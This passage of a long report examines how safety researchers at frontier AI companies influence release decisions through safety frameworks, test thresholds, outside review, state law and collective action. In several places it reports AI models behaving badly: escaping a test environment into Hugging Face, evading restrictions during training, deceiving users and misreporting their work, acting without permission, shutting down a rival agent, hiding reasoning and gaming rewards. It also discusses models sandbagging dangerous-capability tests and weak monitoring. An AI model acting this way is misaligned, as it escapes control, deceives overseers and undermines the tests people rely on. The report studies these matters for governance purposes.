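A monitor can influence those choices if it finds something alarming enough. Shah says that he and many other people whose views matter would change their minds about the danger if an audit caught a model trying to plant a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company. Managers would find such a discovery much harder to dismiss than a researcher's prediction, but they would still have to decide whether to stop using the model.

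## Tying release decisions to test results

A company can decide how it will respond to an alarming test result before anyone gets one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are safety frameworks, written policies that link test results on a company's models to the safeguards it must have in place. If everyone has already agreed that a certain result requires certain safeguards, a researcher who gets that result shouldn't have to win the whole argument the night before a launch, as Thiokol's engineers had to.

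### How a test result reaches a decision

OpenAI went through the full sequence with its Astra model in August 2026, using a threshold it had set long before. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models at the lower "High" level, and also during development for Critical ones.

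OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that staff then tested the model for a few days, and that these tests, along with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI announced this the next day, and the safeguards became mandatory. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also slowed the model's development, as its framework required.

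The safeguards took a lot of computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it watched. But the company also attributed its changes that month to a real break-in. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework therefore doesn't fully explain the company's response.

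Someone with formal authority makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model that reaches the Critical level can still be released if leadership judges its safeguards good enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company announced on 3 September that the model had reached that level.

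### What the testers control

Technical staff design the tests and interpret the results. This gives them a good deal of influence, because somebody has to turn a phrase like "many hardened systems" into something measurable.

Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model can break into at least 5 per cent of well-defended systems. The testers have time for 20 independent attempts, and all of them fail. A model that succeeds exactly 5 per cent of the time would still have about a 36 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95^20). The testers would need 59 straight failures to get that chance below 5 per cent.

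Whether 20 failures are enough depends on the wording of the rule. If the rule requires safeguards only when a test shows that the model is dangerous, the company can launch without them. If it requires safeguards unless the tests rule the danger out, the company has to install them or run another 39 attempts. A rushed test helps whoever wants to launch under the first rule but delays the launch under the second, so the second rule gives product managers a reason to allow testers more time. OpenAI applied the second kind of rule to Astra, and Thiokol's engineers would have been much better off with it.

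The calculation assumes that the model performs as well as it can. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Beth Barnes worried that a model that reasons at length in private before answering might recognise a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately do a mediocre job. She thought this unlikely in early 2025, but pointed out that a dangerous model clever enough to hide its abilities would get the same result as a weak one. She also wants testers to find out what a thief could get the model to do with a little extra training, because safeguards added for customers would not stop a thief. An executive can't easily judge whether a test has dealt with these problems and has to rely on the people who ran it.

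Staff can sometimes stop a model themselves. OpenAI wrote in August that its most serious monitoring alerts would page the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This gives them formal authority, but only in a narrow kind of emergency. On 20 September, a model in training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. It is unclear whether this alert was of the most serious kind. If it was, the teams took far longer than the 30 minutes allowed.

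Researchers have much less control over the rule itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies tend to include conditions for halting development, but also procedures for updating the policy. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI moved the risk of models persuading people out of its framework and into other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. That may be a sensible way to handle persuasion, but a researcher who had spent a year learning to measure it could no longer rely on the framework to require a safeguard after a bad result.

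### Managed crises

Neel Nanda likes these frameworks because they create what he calls "managed crises". A threshold can create some of the urgency of a real crisis before anyone gets hurt, while engineers still have time for more than a quick fix.

Nanda's example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached DeepMind's early-warning level for helping people with cyberattacks. DeepMind sets this level below the point at which a model could be dangerous without good safeguards, and it had said it would have safeguards ready by the next threshold. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there was now "a lot of energy and interest" in developing them.

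DeepMind later put probes that detect cyberattacks into Gemini. The warning may have helped the researchers who built them get attention from other teams, although a company would want to stop hackers from using its product anyway. Nanda doesn't describe a meeting or a budget that changed because of the warning, so his example is better evidence of how the mechanism should work than of how much it achieved.

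The approach also lets researchers do the hardest persuading early. Colleagues have little reason to object to a threshold that no model is close to reaching, because agreeing to it doesn't postpone a launch. DeepMind has added deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals, to its framework. Nanda expects it to become easier to add risks that are still mostly theoretical as the evidence for them improves. The drawback is that leaders who agreed to a rule before it affected any launch may change their minds once following it would mean delaying one.

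### Why Shah distrusts fixed commitments

Shah objects to promises that a company can't take back because, he told Wiblin, the best thing to do keeps changing as research progresses. Two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so the models could help with the research. By December 2025, opinion had nearly reversed, because such writing might teach a model to play the part of a malicious AI or tell it about the safeguards it would have to evade. A company that had bound itself to the earlier plan would now be doing something its own safety team thought harmful.

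This is a strong argument against promising to use a particular method, but a weaker one against promising a result. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and that wording can still apply if the method changes. But OpenAI's own leaders decide what is sufficient. So a detailed promise may become outdated, while a flexible one may be too vague to enforce. Shah would rather put the effort into building expert oversight of the companies than into extracting commitments from them.

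Shah also thinks people put too much emphasis on testing every model for dangerous abilities just before release. Abilities have grown fairly smoothly with computing power and labour, so a company can roughly predict what its next model will be able to do. A model's tendency to misbehave is less predictable, because a small change late in training can have a large effect. DeepMind therefore checks before every launch whether a model will do things such as incite violence or help someone write a suicide note. Although Shah is sceptical about commitments, he says DeepMind won't launch a model if these results are bad enough.

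Barnes thinks testing just before release is too late. By then the company has spent heavily on the model, employees want to try it, and a thief could already steal it. She would prefer a company, before training its next model, to estimate how close its best existing one is to each threshold and check which safeguards will be ready in time. It could use three times as much computing power for the next model instead of ten times as much, then stop and test.

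Testers also need enough time, which a threshold alone doesn't guarantee. At smaller AI companies, Barnes said, "everything's a bit last minute", while at larger ones bureaucracy and lawyers get in the way. She was explaining why companies gave outside evaluators such poor access, but the same deadlines can leave a company's own testers short of time. Ideally, she said, a company that relies on tests before release would postpone the release until the evaluators had spent enough time with a stable version of the model.

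### Two launches at OpenAI

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, its first major model since adopting the framework the previous December. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Some employees complained of pressure to finish before the launch, and one said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that this was a poor way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

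The testers found nothing that required OpenAI to hold GPT-4o back, so the company could release it without breaking its rule. But the testers didn't control the launch date. Nobody outside the company knows whether another month of tests would have found anything, and GPT-4o was weak by today's standards. The case still shows how leaders can limit what testers can find by setting the launch date, without overruling anybody.

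In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

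Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within what the user had authorised. The company therefore gave up an improvement that customers would probably have noticed.

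This is one of the clearest cases of researchers' findings stopping a major release, but little is public about how it happened. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not identify the evaluations. OpenAI hasn't said what score would have been good enough. If the model only had to match its predecessor's score, it could have passed with the same faults.

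It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to employee use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. Either body may have considered GPT-6.1 Astra, or Jain's team may have made the final decision.

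The published framework probably didn't determine the decision. Since April 2025 it had tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI improving itself. It did not track deceiving users or exceeding instructions, and in August OpenAI had written that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed a newer internal standard or simply worried its testers. This fits Shah's view that misbehaviour can change sharply from one version to the next, and supports his worry about fixed rules, since a company that had looked only at its published thresholds might have released the model.

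OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that it announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Altman had also joined calls for the industry to slow down. Without that pressure, the same test results might not have stopped a launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

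### Anthropic withdraws a promise

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it withdrew its promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about safety. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that the new version is a plan rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change any of it at any time. He also says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Some of those people were probably researchers deciding where to work.

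The new policy replaces the old promise with several measures. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of planned safety work. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are among those who can block a major advance in capabilities. Anthropic also separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks every company should have to do.

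No known test result prompted the change. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's safety researchers supported it, or whether a model was close to forcing a pause. The main argument for it is that if other companies will build an equally dangerous model anyway, Anthropic reduces the danger only slightly by stopping alone, and may lose whatever influence it has over them. The new risk reports therefore separate a model's total risk from the risk it adds to what competitors are already doing. Under this approach, even if researchers show that a model is dangerous, the decision to pause also depends on what competitors such as OpenAI will do, which researchers can't learn by testing Anthropic's model.

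Anthropic delayed training its next model that November, although no promise required it to. Leaders who are worried enough can evidently act without a rule. The old promise was meant for cases where staff find a danger and leaders would rather carry on. In those cases, researchers can no longer cite it.

### METR checks Anthropic's reasoning

If a company writes the rule, runs the tests and judges the results, outsiders have little reason to trust its conclusion. Anthropic has let METR examine parts of its risk reports using unpublished material. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise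 the public report along the lines it discussed. The criticism seems to have improved the written argument, but METR published the original review in May, about three months after the report's date.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In one experiment where several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, the company's Mythos 5 model shut down a rival agent, according to the Japanese news site ITmedia (2026). In this case, findings by researchers inside the company changed its official position, though only by one step.

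In its October 2026 review of the section on misalignment, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so this reason will get weaker as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

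METR can also publicly disagree with Anthropic about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't make Anthropic act on its opinion. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI "dramatically" accelerating AI research. A separate METR investigation estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra read the policy and the findings and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

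Outside review gives researchers another way to influence a company with their findings, since an embarrassing report may move leaders who ignored an internal memo. It works only if the company shares enough information and staff feel free to answer reviewers' questions. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that one of them linked to contact with METR.

### What three state laws add

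State laws now require some of these previously voluntary practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. A company can still set and revise its own thresholds, but it must publish any significant change and explain it within 30 days, so staff who oppose a change at least know that their employer will have to justify it publicly.

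New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for a frontier AI company, so the publicity may matter more. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits will be mandatory, unlike the access Anthropic chose to give METR.

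The companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices match requirements in California and the European Union. The document overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI says that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own policy. According to TheZvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that this framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. An auditor may be able to check whether a company followed its written rules, but a company that expects an audit also has a reason to write rules that are easy to follow.

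## Collective pressure, public dissent and resignation

A researcher who thinks a company's safety rules are too weak, or that its leaders are ignoring them, can also organise with colleagues, complain in public or resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members respond when an organisation gets worse. They can object from within and try to improve it, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit.

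Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully escape some harms by leaving. A researcher who quits because a lab's models may be dangerous would still be exposed to any harm they cause, and so has a reason to keep objecting.

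### What a threat to leave is worth

Researchers with scarce skills may have bargaining power even if they have no formal authority and argue badly, because a manager can think a researcher is wrong about safety and still not want a competitor to hire them.

Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost a company $500 million, and each researcher who left would cost it $10 million in recruitment and lost progress. If 20 researchers threatened to leave unless the company delayed the model, losing all of them would cost $200 million, so refusing would be cheaper. The delay would be cheaper only if more than 50 would leave. If managers expect one in three to carry out the threat, more than 150 would have to make it. Losing a star researcher might cost as much as losing 50 ordinary ones, but few researchers are that valuable. Staff who want the company to stop building more capable models altogether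 would need the support of a large part of the workforce, because the company would be giving up most of its expected future profits.

This bargaining power may also shrink. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. For now, the people who direct that work may be more valuable than ever. But if models learn to direct it too, the company will lose much less when a researcher resigns.

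### Two occasions when staff won

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The signers threatened to move to Microsoft, which had said it would hire them. That offer made the threat believable, because they could leave without losing their salaries. Their departure would have left OpenAI with almost nobody to build its models. The directors gave way within days, and the staff didn't have to convince them that Altman was trustworthy.

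This episode is the clearest example of the power of a frontier company's staff, who used it against the only people with the formal authority to remove the chief executive. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the three directors most focused on the safety of very advanced AI lost their seats.

The staff had several reasons to sign. Many admired Altman, and the board never properly explained its decision. Many also expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis threatened that sale. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also supported Altman. So the episode doesn't show that staff could defeat a chief executive who had the investors' support.

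According to Transformer, Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe apparently did not sign, although Leike called on the board to resign. By mid-May 2024, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and the other three had left. These departures fit Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google gave way, announcing that it would not renew the contract and publishing principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But the contract was tiny next to Google's revenue, and in 2025 the company dropped the pledge on weapons. Staff who want a frontier company to stop its next model are asking it to give up far more money.

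### The 2024 letter

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", and he says Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement that stopped departing staff from criticising the company. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, his refusal put about $1.7 million in shares at risk, most of what he owned.

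The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, and OpenAI said it would drop the clause and release former staff from it. In his interview with Beth Barnes for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin noted that hundreds of people had put up with the agreements before Kokotajlo objected. Barnes also credited William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo and Saunders got OpenAI to change a specific practice without first winning over its leaders, although the press coverage probably mattered as much as their refusal.

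On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The signers asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. As Computer Weekly reported, they accepted that once an adequate channel for such reports existed, staff should use it before going public. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

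The letter asked for the freedom to warn people. A company could have accepted all of it without delaying a single model.

### From private complaint to public resignation

Two researchers resigned publicly within a week of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and she thought advertising would give the company a reason to use that information to influence them. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, wrote that "the world is in peril". According to Scripps News, he also suggested that it had become hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions.

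Neither resignation had an obvious effect on safety decisions. That same month, Anthropic withdrew its promise to slow down or stop. There is no evidence that Sharma left because of this, but losing such a senior safety researcher did not prevent it.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, staff at several labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so the statement was hardly a protest against management. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later guessed that the nearly 1,400 people who had signed by then made up 8 to 10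 per cent of all frontier lab staff.

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic, which he believed was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety job, but felt even that would make him "complicit in the race". He resigned in September and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

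Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Within days, Coxon's post had more than 100 million views and three senators with very different views on AI were supporting the same bill (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026).

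Coxon had helped build models, so he had skills that labs find hard to replace. But Anthropic could easily survive the loss of one such person, and once he had resigned, he could no longer threaten to leave. After that, his influence came from public attention.

His resignation also encouraged people who stayed. A New York Times report in The Irish Times describes staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing it in encrypted chats and at private dinners. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Six people told the newspaper that some staff were urging senior executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

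That week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold a company to its safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that staff ask themselves whether to leave and, if they stay, how to use their leverage. How to use leverage is often the more useful question, because a group that has not yet left still has bargaining power.

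### What changed in words and in practice

Leaders quickly responded with statements. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay saying that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Four weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

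Both statements left the companies a lot of discretion. Altman's depended on what competitors did, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Amodei had called for binding regulation in June and signed the joint statement in July, so he already held much of this view before Coxon resigned. The resignation may still have made him speak sooner or more strongly.

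Some of the most important changes came first. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after testing its hacking abilities, and both companies paused some training to investigate models that had acted without permission. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader shift in how the labs think about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Yet on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

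OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Both decisions were costly, and staff pressure may have contributed to them. It may even have contributed to the August changes, because staff had been meeting privately since the break-in. But the companies also faced alarming test results and pressure from politicians and investors. Much better evidence of staff power would be a costly delay that followed a staff demand at a time when no model had misbehaved.

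Two people told The New York Times that the labs feared breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to pause. This is a real difficulty for leaders who agree with their staff, but others could use it as a convenient excuse.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources thought AI's power was growing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. Many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's summary, they worried that models trained with rewards were learning to get round safeguards to earn a higher score, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave deceptive explanations. Some staff thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

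They also disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Barnes similarly argued in 2025 that if a company releases a model without publishing its weights, outside experts can test it and raise the alarm, and the company can withdraw it. If the model stays internal, the public may never find out how dangerous it is. So staff who block a release could make the danger harder to see, unless they also limit internal use and let outsiders examine the model.

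Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are in companies with thousands of employees. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models six days after the Axios report, but the report may not have caused the pause. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today. The same internal debate may have led staff to talk to Axios and leaders to slow down.

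### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

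Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Their letter also said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

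OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what their letter covered. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

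OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for good legal reasons, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found, and they have reputations to protect. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is more sympathetic to the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record, but accepts that the company may have had a reason it can't easily share.

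OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. The year before, he had written an internal memo about weak security, which he later shared with some of the directors. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. Barnes doesn't know the details of his case, but she suspects that nearly everyone at these companies technically leaks something, so a company that wants to get rid of someone can search their documents until it finds an offence.

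Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, other researchers don't know exactly what the three did wrong. Someone who works with METR may now share less than the rules allow, to be safe. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, so it should be able to write those rules without discussing anybody's case.

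### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity. This leaves a large gap at AI companies, because a company can legally do many things its own researchers consider dangerous.

California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority over them about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give them a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company.

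The law protects only certain employees, disclosures and recipients. Coxon might not have qualified because he worked on pretraining, and a post on social media is not a report to the attorney general. The law also does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports. Whether it helps someone in Korbak's position therefore depends on what they disclosed, to whom, and why the company dismissed them.

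New York City's council is considering paying whistleblowers who report AI companies a share of any resulting fines, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. This could make up for some lost salary and equity, but only if the company has broken a rule that carries a fine.

Barnes counts readiness to blow the whistle among the good reasons to join a lab, because regulators often have to rely on what companies tell them. She suspects that people who join for pay and status are less likely to have the courage to do it. She also thinks labs tend to avoid hiring people with very strong principles, which she considers partly reasonable because people willing to act alone sometimes do unhelpful things.

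### Szilard's petition

Barnes, who reads about the history of nuclear weapons, sees a parallel in the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Szilard helped persuade the American government to look into building an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. By May 1945 Germany had surrendered, and he was trying to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan.

That month he met James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state. (Barnes remembers him as the incoming secretary of war.) Byrnes asked how the government would explain its spending to Congress if it had nothing to show for it. Barnes expects investors to ask AI companies the same question once the companies have paid to train a model, which is one of her reasons for wanting safety checks before training.

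Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed the final version, dated 17 July 1945. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. An earlier, more strongly worded version had 59 signatures.

The petition contained secrets, so it had to go through official channels. It reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who strongly disliked Szilard. Groves held it until 1 August, then sent it to the office of the secretary of war. Truman was still abroad after meeting Allied leaders at Potsdam and probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

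The petition might have failed even if Groves had not delayed it. The military had its orders by 25 July. In June, a panel of leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, had told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly. Oppenheimer also kept the petition from circulating at Los Alamos, where scientists were building the weapon. The Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the work, so its scientists could not have stopped the bomb by resigning, and secrecy prevented them from appealing to the public.

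Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Barnes says very few others left, even though many had joined only to beat the Nazis. She thinks the project had acquired its own momentum, and she sees something similar in AI companies that say they must be first because their competitors are less careful, then carry on when the facts about those competitors change.

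AI researchers are in a stronger position than Szilard was. Coxon could reach millions of people in a day, and labs will need researchers for the next model as well as this one. But researchers could repeat Szilard's mistake and wait until their part of the work is finished.

### The work of organising

Most people who join a collective protest don't need to be persuasive, but somebody has to organise it. Suppose one researcher out of 100 will speak out alone, a second will join once one other person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. All 100 will speak out. But if the second researcher is slightly more nervous and waits for two others, the first speaks out alone and nobody follows, although the group's opinions have hardly changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to explain why similar crowds can behave differently.

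An organiser can solve this by asking people privately what it would take for them to join. The organiser could also collect signatures and keep them secret until, say, 300 people have signed, so nobody has to go first. This requires patience, discretion, a good list of colleagues and probably a lawyer. A researcher can do it without being charming, as long as colleagues trust them with their names.

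The organiser also has to decide what to ask for. The July statement attracted senior executives partly because it didn't ask their companies to do anything immediately. Szilard gained signatures when he softened his petition. By contrast, OpenAI's staff in 2023 made a precise demand, and everyone could see whether the board had met it. The demand was easy to make because nearly all the staff wanted the same thing. Staff who are worried about AI agree much less. Some want better monitoring, some want a slower pace and some want training to stop.

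They could look for a demand that all three groups support and that managers can't satisfy just by issuing a statement. For example, they could ask the company to delay its next training run until an outside evaluator has published a review of its monitoring. An organiser would need technical colleagues to specify what the review should test, and would have to make the demand before the company paid for the run.

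## Which roles suit technical staff

A researcher's choice of job largely determines which decisions they can affect and how much of the week they will spend persuading people. The table compares five roles inside a frontier AI company with three outside. Many real jobs combine two or three of these roles.

| Role | What it demands | Decisions within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company researcher | Good experiments, clearly explained | Which techniques the company tries | Needs someone senior to carry findings further |
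| Engineer who installs safeguards | Software skill and patience with other teams' code | Filters, monitors and training data in products | No say over launch dates or training runs |
| Company evaluator | Careful tests and firmness about unwelcome results | Required safeguards, sometimes a release | Leaders set the rules and the time for testing |
| Adviser or team lead | Technical credibility, judgement and many meetings | Releases, occasionally strategy | Few positions, and leaders can stop listening |
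| Internal policy staff | Writing, negotiation and knowledge of institutions | Safety frameworks and what the company asks of governments | Works for a company with an interest in the rules |
| Outside evaluator | Testing skill and independence | What the public and company leaders learn about a model | Mostly depends on the company for access |
| Independent researcher | Original ideas and self-direction | Techniques any lab could adopt | Someone inside has to install them |
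| Government expert | Explaining technical matters to officials, usually for less pay | Laws and tests that apply to every company | Politicians decide |

Policy work inside a company is probably the least familiar of these roles to most researchers. Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that his small team at Google DeepMind advises on norms, regulations and institutions, and tries to foresee problems that more powerful AI will bring. The team works closely with the technical safety staff. A researcher who enjoys writing could do well there, because somebody has to check that a test can measure what a proposed rule describes. But 80,000 Hours warns in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that policy staff help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

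A team lead can have influence even when executives aren't listening. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he achieves much more by helping 10 or 20 other researchers improve than he could by working alone. According to Wiblin, seven of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored by mid-2025 were doing important work at frontier companies, and several others had important government or regulatory jobs. Some of these people can influence decisions that Nanda can't.

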